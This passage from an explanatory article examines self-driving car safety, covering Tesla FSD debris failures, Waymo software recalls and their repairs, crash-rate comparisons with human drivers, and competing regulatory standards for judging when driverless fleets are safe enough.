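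This works because whether the simple channel is perfect is a fixed fact about the program, whatever object is in the road. An object that is unusually hard to detect makes the complex channel more likely to fail but doesn't change whether the simple one is perfect. If the complex channel misses one piece of debris in 100, and there is a 10% chance that the simple one is imperfect, the two together miss at most one in 1,000. This is an upper limit because even an imperfect channel would catch some of the debris.

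The assessor's doubts about the two channels may still be connected. For example, if both teams relied on the same mistaken requirement, both channels could be wrong in the same way. Littlewood and Rushby use a third number to allow for such shared doubts, and extend the argument to cases where the simple channel intervenes when it shouldn't.

The argument suits a second channel with a narrow task, such as braking whenever a valid distance reading is shorter than the stopping distance. Engineers might make such a program perfect and have good reason to believe it is. They couldn't plausibly claim perfection for a program that distinguishes debris from harmless bags. Even a perfect braking rule doesn't help if the lidar gets no reading from the ramp.

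The one in 1,000 is also an average over two possibilities, that the simple channel is perfect in every car or that it is flawed in every car. Over 1,000 encounters with debris, there would be a 90% chance of no misses and a 10% chance of up to about ten. A second channel can make the worst outcome much less severe, but the cars would still share any fault.

### One repair for every car

A company that runs the same program in all its cars can also fix them all with one update. A person who hits a ramp may drive more carefully afterwards, but other people's driving doesn't improve. Waymo began sending out a correction nine days after the Phoenix collisions, and all 444 cars had it by 12 January 2024. It updated all the affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025 after cars had driven past stopped school buses, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

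After the power cut, Waymo added alerts for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out. A Waymo director said the cars then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

Repairs also change the calculation for the 1,000 ramps. Suppose the shared software misses the ramp every time, but the company notices and repairs all its cars after 50 encounters. The fleet then has 50 misses instead of 1,000. Since the fault had only a 1% chance of existing, the expected number of misses falls from 10 to 0.5. Random misses have no common cause to repair, so their expected number stays at 10. A shared fault can therefore do less harm on average than random misses if the company repairs it quickly and the repair works, which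 has not always happened.

Debris makes these conditions harder to meet. Someone has to notice the failure and work out its cause, which is difficult if the car ran over something nobody could identify afterwards. Even if they find the cause, a fix for one rare kind of object may prevent few further collisions.

A repair also comes too late for the first car, and sometimes for the next few. The two collisions in Phoenix happened only minutes apart, so no software update could have prevented the second, but a warning might have. If one car hits or swerves around a ramp, the company could tell its other cars to leave that lane before they reach the ramp, without changing their software.

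The number of failures before a repair arrives also depends on the size of the fleet. Waymo took 32 days after the Phoenix collisions to update its last affected car. Its fleet has since grown to more than 4,000 cars, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*. That is about nine times as many as were in the recall. If each car drives as much as before, Waymo will probably discover a rare fault sooner, but its cars will also meet the trigger about nine times as often during a repair that takes 32 days.

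A faulty update can reach every car as easily as a good update can. A company can limit this risk by updating a few cars first and watching them before it updates the rest. But those few cars may not encounter a rare hazard, such as a ramp, during the trial, and the rest of the fleet keeps the old fault while the company waits.

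## Failures on public roads, and repairs that did not hold

In September 2025, Justin Demaree, who makes videos as Bearded Tesla Guy, left San Diego with a friend in a nearly new Model Y, hoping that Full Self-Driving (Supervised) would take them to the East Coast without their help. About 60 miles into the trip, according to Dnistran (2025) in *Tesla Fan Attempts Coast-To-Coast FSD Drive*, the car ran over a metal ramp on a freeway at roughly 75 miles an hour, and the software neither braked nor swerved.

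The car briefly left the ground. The impact sheared off a bracket at the front, and at the next charging stop the battery would not charge. The repair estimate was more than $22,000, including about $17,000 for a new battery. Tesla paid for the battery under warranty because the old one's error codes showed a problem from before the collision. A technician thought the impact might have made that problem worse.

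Jalopnik's *Tesla Influencers Attempt Coast-To-Coast FSD Trip. They Don't Make It Very Far* describes the object as a large piece of metal, presumably from a support beam, so two reporters covering the same collision disagreed about what the car hit. Neither reporter says how long the object was in view. With a response time of half a second and braking at 7 m/s², a car travelling at 75 miles an hour needs 97 metres to stop. At that speed, it covers 97 metres in just under three seconds. If the metal was in view for less time than that, the software could not have stopped the car before hitting it, but it could have reduced the force of the impact. Since the software didn't brake, it probably either missed the object or treated it as something the car could drive over. The person in the driver's seat, who was responsible for the car, didn't avoid the metal either.

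Jalopnik also mentions a test by the car review company Edmunds in which a 2026 Model Y did not avoid debris in the road and the tester had to steer around it.

### A fallen tree, four times

In August 2026, two Tesla owners posted videos of a newer version, FSD v14.1 Lite, failing to stop for fallen wood. Williams describes both in *Tesla's FSD Lite Seems To Have A Hard Time Seeing Trees*. In one, a car drives at night towards a fallen tree in the middle of the road and doesn't slow down until the driver brakes. The other appears to show a car hitting a big log at 32 miles an hour, a speed at which a car needs only about 22 metres to stop.

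The driver who met the tree said he tried the same spot three more times and the software failed each time. He presumably tried again because of the first failure, so only the three repeats are a fair test. Three failures in three tries imply, with 95% confidence, that the software would fail at least 37% of the time at that spot in those conditions, which suggests a systematic weakness rather than a one-off error.

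Testers have also seen the opposite pattern. Dnistran quotes the director of AMCI Testing, a research firm that drove an earlier version for more than 1,000 miles, as saying that the software might handle a situation many times, often on the same stretch of road, and then inexplicably fail. The same program can show both patterns, depending on how far an object's score is from the detector's threshold.

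FSD Lite runs on Tesla's Hardware 3, a computer and camera system from 2019. Its cameras have 1.2 megapixels, compared with 5 in the newer version. If both cover the same view, the older camera records about half as much detail in each direction, so an object has to be about half as far away to look equally sharp. That would make a low ramp much harder to detect, but a tree with all its branches is large, so camera resolution is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

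These owners' videos prove that the supervised software can miss large, solid objects in its path, but they don't show how often. People are more likely to post a drive on which something went wrong, and Demaree also claimed to have driven 1,000 miles from Florida to Indiana without taking over. Nobody has counted the ramps, trees and logs that Teslas have avoided, so the same few videos could exist whether the software missed one object in ten or one in 10,000.

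Driverless cars have had less time to encounter debris at high speed. Waymo expanded its freeway driving in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles only in 2025, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo has filed at least seven recalls besides the one after its cars hit a towed pickup, and none of them were about loose debris. But several involved problems that could also arise with a ramp in a car's lane, such as judging how much damage an object would do.

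### What Waymo reported in its recalls

A *software recall* is a manufacturer's formal report of a safety defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The manufacturer usually repairs the defect by sending an update to every car. Waymo owns its cars, so it can finish the repair before filing, and it did so in four of these seven cases.

| What the cars did | Filed | Cars | From first listed event to repair of every car | Most likely kind of problem |
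|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a pole | June 2024 | 672 | 16 days | Perception error, with a gap in the map |
| Hit gates and chains | May 2025 | 1,212 | Two years | Perception or planning |
| Passed stopped school buses | December 2025 | 3,067 | 8 weeks | Specification gap exposed by an update |
| Drove into floodwater | May 2026 | 3,791 | Only temporary limits when filed | Specification gap |
| Entered freeway construction zones | June 2026 | 3,871 | 11 weeks | Perception miss, wrong priorities or both |
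| Entered closed freeway lanes | November 2026 | 4,488 | No repair when filed | Unclear |
| Moved off after an officer's signal to stop | November 2026 | 4,488 | 26 weeks | Specification gap or coding fault |

The last column is an interpretation, because Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect empty or entered "not reported" in all five filings from June 2024 to June 2026. The descriptions of the defects still contain clues about the cause.

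In *Waymo updates software after robotaxi drives into telephone pole*, Wessling (2024) reports that an empty Waymo car on its way to a passenger pulled over in a Phoenix alley and hit a wooden telephone pole at 8 miles an hour. Poles stood on both sides of the alley, level with the road and not behind a kerb. Waymo said such a collision required four conditions. The pole had to be in the car's path, and it had to be inside the boundaries of the road, with no hard road edge marked between it and the driving surface on the map. The perception system had to give the pole a low "damage score", and no other object that the car would avoid could be nearby.

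A car needs a damage score for debris, since a plastic bag should score low and a steel ramp high. If perception software can score a utility pole too low, it could also score a ramp too low. Waymo corrected both the software and the map, but only the software fix could help with a ramp, because no map shows where one will fall off a trailer. Cruise's earlier crash into an articulated bus, which also led to a recall, similarly depended on several conditions occurring together.

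Waymo's cars took much longer to stop hitting gates and chains. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists seven such collisions between December 2022 and April 2024 and nine more between February and December 2024. Waymo attributes them to how the software detected the object or how it responded, so the problem could have been in perception, planning or both. A chain across a driveway is thin, so a detector could miss it for the same reason it would miss a distant ramp. But NHTSA said several of the incidents it was investigating involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 automated vehicles after minor crashes* (2025).

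Waymo says it was already working on this weakness when NHTSA began investigating. Its final update reached the whole fleet in December 2024 and "significantly reduced the likelihood" of these collisions. Waymo didn't claim to have eliminated them, or report how many gates and chains its cars had approached safely. Without that number, nobody can work out from the 16 collisions how often the software failed, or how large the reduction was.

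The floodwater case is different because the software detected the hazard. On 20 April 2026, an empty car met a flooded section of a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the defect is that on faster roads the car "may slow but not stop". This looks like a gap in the specification for how the car should respond to water. The designers might have had a reason for not requiring a stop, since stopping on a fast road for a harmless puddle could cause a rear-end crash. They would face the same choice between stopping and driving on with an object that might be a ramp or a piece of cardboard.

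Waymo first responded by keeping its cars off fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. NHTSA replied that Waymo still had to describe a remedy in an amended report. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

The recall about police signals involved a crash on 8 May 2026. A Waymo car correctly stopped when an officer directing traffic at an intersection signalled it to. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which summarises Waymo's filing 26E087, crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

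It is unclear from the summary whether the designers never required the car to keep obeying an officer it could no longer see, or did require it and a coding fault cancelled the officer's instruction. A car approaching debris must also remember what it can no longer see, because a van can hide a ramp that perception detected a second earlier. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

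Waymo reported no injuries from the pole, gate, school-bus or closed-lane incidents, but in 2023 a driverless Cruise vehicle seriously injured a pedestrian.

### School buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars had a feature that kept them out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After the change, a car that had stopped for a bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way.

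Getting out of a bus's way is usually sensible, and the feature had caused no such trouble before August. The new predictions exposed the lack of a rule that staying stopped for children takes priority over letting the bus through, which Waymo's correction added. Miles driven before the update could not have revealed the problem, which supports Littlewood's view that assessors should not judge changed software by its record from before the change.

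Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September, soon after the release had spread through the fleet. In October, its engineers investigated a rise in cars passing school buses and found the cause. On 30 October, Waymo decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next scheduled release, and every affected car had it by 17 November. The company linked 12 police citations to the behaviour and reported no collisions.

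The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted more violations than that. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports 19. In one, a car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were getting on and off buses, and that Waymo refused. By 1 December, two weeks after the repair, the district had counted a 20th citation.

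Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said at the time that the update had made the cars better than human drivers in this respect, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). He gave no violation rate for the cars or human drivers.

An incident on 12 January 2026 shows how a car could pass a bus even if the update worked as intended. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and recommends improvements, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

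Five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo car did, so Peña's comparison with human drivers may well be right, at least for Austin. But the December recall corrected how the software itself decides to move off, and in this case a person had told the car to go. The findings are preliminary, and the investigators had not yet determined a probable cause.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, which examines whether a repair was adequate. The agency had found that most incidents reported during its investigation happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said it had updated every car. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

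The repair may have had some effect even if most incidents happened after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the correction reached every car, and NHTSA opened its query almost a year after that. If all the earlier incidents happened in those nine weeks, the number after the repair could exceed the number before it even if the weekly rate had fallen by four-fifths. But Waymo's statement about citations suggests that most of the later incidents happened before the end of March, within about 19 weeks of the repair. In that case, the weekly rate could have fallen only by about half.

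Waymo's fleet also grew, and police, bus drivers and school districts had started watching for its cars. To judge the repair properly, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars encountered before and after it, and how often they remained stopped. Counting violations is enough to show that some cars still broke the law.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo had to correct its cars' behaviour at freeway closures more than once. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and entered planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars identified and responded to closures.

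On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and entered an active construction area. Elliot Slade, who was riding in a Waymo that month, told CBS that the car sped up as it entered a construction zone, that police chased it, and that he thought he and his fiancée, who was with him, were going to die.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons for the May entries. The software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or it may have given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second is a particular concern with debris. A car that swerves away from a ramp may move into a closed lane because it looks empty.

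Waymo stopped its driverless freeway service again after its cars entered construction zones in May, and began releasing new software on 16 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards, and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. Waymo also gave its remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered a zone. It began returning cars to the freeways on 25 June, and all its driverless cars had the new software by 29 June.

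Waymo's cars had eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. AutoSpies and TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* give these figures from Waymo's November filing, number 26E086. The dates may reflect the period Waymo reviewed, so they don't show that the cars stayed out of closed lanes all summer.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, cited incidents involving Waymo cars. On 5 November, three entered a construction zone on Highway 101, and the next day another tried to pass police vehicles on a San Francisco freeway, according to Kelety (2026) in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. The police were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind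 them.

Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that traffic breaks are often meant to let crews remove debris or clear a crash. If a ramp fell onto a busy freeway, a self-driving car might therefore reach the patrol cars before the ramp. If it drove past them, it would head towards both the ramp and the people picking it up.

The June update was also supposed to improve how cars responded to emergency vehicles, but Waymo described that improvement as applying when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone, so it may not have applied during the traffic break. The April entries involved ramp signs, the May entries involved cones, and the traffic break involved moving police cars. A human driver would recognise all of these as ways of closing a road, but a repair based on one won't necessarily help with the others. Debris poses the same problem and takes many more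 forms.

California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It said they posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. According to CBS News, the DMV also said the latest incidents came despite an earlier restriction and after corrective measures. Waymo also suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the order did not apply.

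Waymo filed its two recalls on 19 November. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that a spokesperson called them voluntary and "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach". Waymo did choose to file them, but "voluntary" can make a recall sound more optional than it is. In the pole and gate filings, Waymo gave its reporting obligations as the reason for filing.

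According to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026), Waymo also called the freeway episodes "largely isolated incidents" and emphasised that none of the incidents in closed lanes had caused a collision or an injury. This counts in Waymo's favour, since its cars may be good at avoiding workers and equipment even where they should not be driving. But 11 incidents are too few to show that such driving is safe. Even if they were independent, 11 incidents without a collision would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision in almost one incident in four. The evidence is weaker than that because cars that enter the same closure on the same day are not independent.

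The word "isolated" is harder to defend, because the June filing lists 13 entries on three dates and the November filing adds 11 incidents. Waymo's freeway mileage would show whether such incidents are rare per mile. The DMV does not need that rate to conclude that a repair failed to prevent the behaviour it targeted, because the incidents have recurred after two sets of corrections.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the closed-lane recall covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles by the end of November. Waymo was still working on a permanent repair and meanwhile kept the cars off freeways. The restriction prevents more entries into closed lanes and also keeps the cars off the roads where debris is most dangerous.

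California will lift its restriction once Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo is still testing on freeways, with trained specialists behind the wheel. When a specialist steers away from a row of cones or a ladder, Waymo has to work out what the car would have done on its own, as Tesla must when an owner takes over. A specialist who waits to see what the car does puts road workers at risk.

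## Crash records and the question of what is safe enough

California's order still lets Waymo's cars drive on streets other than freeways, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). On those streets, the cars crash far less often than human drivers do, despite known faults in their software. Such a fleet can therefore prevent injuries, but people disagree about whether that is enough to trust it.

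### Waymo's record on city streets

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table compares its crashes with those that human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals reflect chance variation in Waymo's counts but not uncertainty in the human benchmark.

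| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

Waymo's researchers build the benchmark from police-reported crashes and total mileage in the counties where the company's cars operate, keeping only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. They include crashes regardless of who was at fault. They count crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because a collision between two human drivers goes on both drivers' records, just as a collision with a Waymo goes on Waymo's. They also give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, since crash rates are generally higher in the dense parts of a city.

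The benchmark for injury crashes also accounts for the 32% that, by NHTSA's estimate, nobody reports to the police. This correction raises the benchmark by almost half. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. The other two benchmarks have no such correction, so they may understate Waymo's advantage.

Waymo's researchers have published these methods in peer-reviewed papers. The latest, from 2025, covers 56.7 million miles and sorts crashes into eleven types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), which summarizes the results, reports that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Intersections also show the largest reduction in the newer figures, with 15 injury crashes compared with the 404 expected from the benchmark. The reduction in rear-end crashes was much smaller, with 88 compared with an expected 169.

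The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American car insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, which has not yet been peer-reviewed, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports that companies had filed with NHTSA up to the end of 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers (95% interval 60% to 75%). Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

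The IIHS study also provides some evidence about needless braking. If Waymo's cars often braked hard for shadows and plastic bags, other drivers should rear-end them more often. Drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they did human-driven ones. That figure is based on only 13 crashes, so the true rates could be about equal, but there is no sign of a large problem on city streets.

### Three deaths

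Three people have died in crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars, and Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). The first of these crashes, in San Francisco in January 2025, involved an empty Waymo and at least five other vehicles. Later that year, a motorcyclist in Arizona hit a Waymo and was thrown into the road. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026) reports that in both cases a human driver hit an empty Waymo from behind. One Waymo was standing in traffic and the other was slowing to turn into a car park.

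The third death was in Dallas in August 2026. A car hit a pedestrian and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes by the end of June, fewer than expected of human drivers but not few enough to show that the cars are safer. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers were involved in one fatal crash for every 45 million miles on comparable roads, or about six in 271 million miles. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have two or fewer over that distance about 6% of the time. RAND's figure of 275 million miles would have been enough only if there had been no deaths. Waymo agrees that it has driven too few miles to judge its death rate.

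Waymo relies partly on simulation. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on how accurate the simulator is, and the crashes all came from one suburb.

### How far to trust the comparison

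Gizmodo points out that Waymo employees helped write much of the research on Waymo's safety. Waymo replied that the papers are peer-reviewed and that researchers can get the raw data. In The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, Timothy Lee, who writes Understanding AI, said he could think of no obvious crash data that Waymo ought to release but doesn't, though he would still prefer outsiders to do more of the analysis.

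Outsiders still depend on the company for data. Federal rules require operators to report crashes but not mileage, so Teoh and colleagues had to use Waymo's mileage figures. They also relied on crash descriptions that the operators had written. Jang used a language model to identify from such descriptions which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the location of the damage indicated that the self-driving car had struck the other vehicle, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only seven of them.

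Empty cars also lower robotaxis' injury figures, because a robotaxi on its way to pick up a passenger has nobody inside to be hurt. Among crashes that caused an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, Jang found that somebody was hurt in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. For driverless cars with people inside, the share was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo reasonably replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by as much as injury crashes.

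The choice of benchmark makes a bigger difference. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains part of the gap. Most of the rest probably comes from geography, because Waymo gives extra weight to the streets its cars use most, while Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, which is 90% below the higher benchmark but only 47% below the lower one. They did better than people on either benchmark, but the size of the advantage is much less certain than it appears from the narrow intervals in the table.

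Some critics object that the human benchmark includes old cars and distracted drivers. They told Infobae (*Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes*, 2026) that the comparison mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. The reinsurance company Swiss Re and Waymo tested part of this objection with insurance claims from 25 million miles of driving. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from 2018 to 2021, so the age of the cars explains very little of the difference. The study could not separate out attentive, sober drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

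All these figures also pool several versions of the software. Waymo says this is normal in road-safety research because dividing the miles by version would leave too few crashes in each group. But some recent driving can be isolated by subtracting the totals to the end of March, given in Waymo (2026), from the June totals. That leaves about 50 million miles, over which the benchmark predicts about eight crashes with serious injuries and about 160 with any injury. Waymo's recorded total of serious-injury crashes didn't rise, and its total of all injury crashes rose by about 28. Some serious cases may still be missing because Waymo waits for police reports before classifying them, but the newer software seems at least as safe on average as the old.

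Carol Flannagan, a road-safety researcher at the University of Michigan, says in Waymo's announcement that the consistent results across cities strengthen the conclusions. But that consistency is not evidence about roads the cars have hardly used. Analysts quoted by Quartz note that the cars keep to urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, and the data include little or no driving in snow.

### What a good average can hide

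In the three months when Waymo recorded no new crashes with serious injuries, one of its cars drove into floodwater and 13 entered freeway construction zones. The crash figures don't reflect these incidents, because the flooded car was empty and the comparison excludes freeways.

Poor handling of debris could go unnoticed in the overall crash figures because debris injuries are so rare. The AAA Foundation's estimates imply one for every 585 million miles driven by people. Over Waymo's 271 million miles, human drivers would therefore have about half an injury from debris, among roughly 1,000 injury crashes of all kinds. If Waymo's cars were ten times worse than people at avoiding debris, they would have about four more injuries, and the published reduction in injury crashes would still round to 82%.

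Many collisions with debris would never enter the comparison. Teoh and colleagues excluded 76 incidents that they did not consider crashes, such as running over small road debris. This was fair to Waymo, since few people would report such incidents, but it removes cases in which the software may have missed an object that happened to do no harm. A driverless car that ran over a metal ramp and needed $22,000 of repairs would not count in Waymo's main figures either, unless someone was hurt or an airbag deployed. Since June 2025, NHTSA has excused companies from reporting the most minor incidents, so outside researchers will probably see fewer of these cases.

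Koopman objects to averages for this reason. He argues that risk matters more than frequency, so a company must deal with a rare event if it could be severe. In his view, a dangerous mistake that hurts nobody is still a safety problem, because "getting lucky doesn't scale". He told Infobae that dashboards of overall safety can serve as public relations and play down such cases.

His argument doesn't refute Waymo's figures. The cars have prevented real injuries, and a reduction of more than 800 injury crashes is too large to be luck. But the figures measure safety in city driving as a whole, and they provide almost no evidence about safety on a freeway ramp.

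### Rival standards for trust

Imagine a fleet with Waymo's overall record whose cars miss low steel objects. Whether it is safe enough depends on the standard.

The strictest option is to demand software with almost no faults. Butler and Finelli's aircraft target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions comes close to this. Few specialists seem to ask this of cars, but Jonathan Adkins of the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents state safety offices, thinks the public has. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he complains that people have expected self-driving cars to be flawless while quietly accepting deaths from human driving. The imaginary fleet would fail this standard, and so would every other fleet, because no company can show that its software has no faults left. Keeping the cars off the road would also bring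 back most of the injuries they prevent.

Adkins prefers to compare the cars with human drivers. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that everyone agrees self-driving cars must perform better than human drivers, although companies have no common way to measure it. Waymo cites a RAND model in which deploying cars only slightly safer than people prevented more harm than waiting for much better ones. The fleet easily passes a comparison with human drivers, and it would pass even if it hit every ramp it encountered, as long as ramps remained rare enough.

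IIHS supplied some of the best evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, but it doesn't conclude from this that they are safe enough. Teoh and colleagues write that a fleet isn't "safe" just because it has a lower crash rate than people, since the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. The institute's president, David Harkey, calls the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but says in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that federal data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

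A third standard is that the cars should handle every hazard at least as well as a careful person would. The Japanese manufacturers' "careful driver", which the JAIST researchers used to test Autoware, applies it to individual traffic situations. NHTSA used similar reasoning when it objected that Waymo's cars had hit objects a competent driver would avoid. Waymo tests its software against a model of an unimpaired driver who is looking at the hazard, but doesn't use that model in its crash statistics.

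Under this standard, the imaginary fleet fails if it hits steel that a careful driver would have seen in time. Hitting a ramp that a van hid until the last second may not count as a failure, because a careful driver may hit it too. Testers would have to decide how far away such a driver notices a grey object 15 centimetres high, and whether that driver would brake, swerve or drive over it. They would have to do the same for every other hazard, and nobody can list them all. Applied without exceptions, this standard could bar a fleet for handling one rare object badly, even if the fleet prevents hundreds of injuries.

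Koopman thinks companies need to catch enough of the rare cases for people to accept the risk from the rest. He thinks this is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all. Meanwhile, he wants companies to follow safety standards, submit to independent checks and fix a problem the first time it appears, without waiting for an injury.

A *safety case* is meant to put such a judgement in writing, as a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL 4600, a voluntary standard that Koopman helped to write, sets out what the argument should cover and calls for independent assessment, but doesn't set a maximum crash rate. In its own version, Waymo groups the possible hazards, sets acceptance criteria for each group, and checks every new release against them. The overall goal is the "absence of unreasonable risk". Waymo says it uses this process, not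 its crash statistics, to decide whether a release is safe enough.

If the company knows that its cars miss low steel objects, it has to address them in its safety case. It could correct the software, keep the cars on slow streets where they have time to stop, or argue that the remaining risk is acceptably small. A reviewer could reject that argument even if the fleet's average was excellent. But if nobody has thought of low steel objects, the safety case may look complete while the fault remains. Its value depends on the evidence and on the people who question it. Waymo's process, for example, approved the August 2025 release that made its cars drive past school buses.

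Regulators can combine these standards. Under California's freeway ban, the cars can still prevent injuries on city streets, where their average safety record is good, while the company works on a hazard they handle badly. For the imaginary fleet, a similar restriction would remove most of the danger from debris and keep most of the benefit.

### What the law requires

Neither the United States, the United Kingdom nor the UN requires fault-free software.

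American manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, which cover brakes, lights and crash protection, among other things. None of these standards covers whether a driverless car can recognise debris. Federal law requires a company to recall vehicles with a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, but only after someone discovers that the defect is dangerous. States control where the cars may operate and apply their own traffic laws. In Denver, a city official told Westword that Waymo must obey the same rules as any other vehicle and would be liable for a crash its car caused.

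Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closer to the careful-driver standard. The government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive itself to an acceptably safe standard and with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. The government must also publish safety principles designed to make such cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act doesn't settle whether a car has to match those drivers on every hazard or only overall, so whether the imaginary fleet would be authorised depends on how officials write and apply the principles. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

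UN Regulation No. 157, which the United States has not adopted, covers cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane while a person remains available to take over. These cars must be free of unreasonable risk and must not cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Debris on a motorway is foreseeable, so a car that hit a ramp in plain view would probably break this rule, even if its overall safety record were good. The regulation also requires a test that the car doesn't brake hard for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole cover. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft regulation for automated driving more generally, which would require manufacturers to present a safety case and let the authorities audit how they manage safety.
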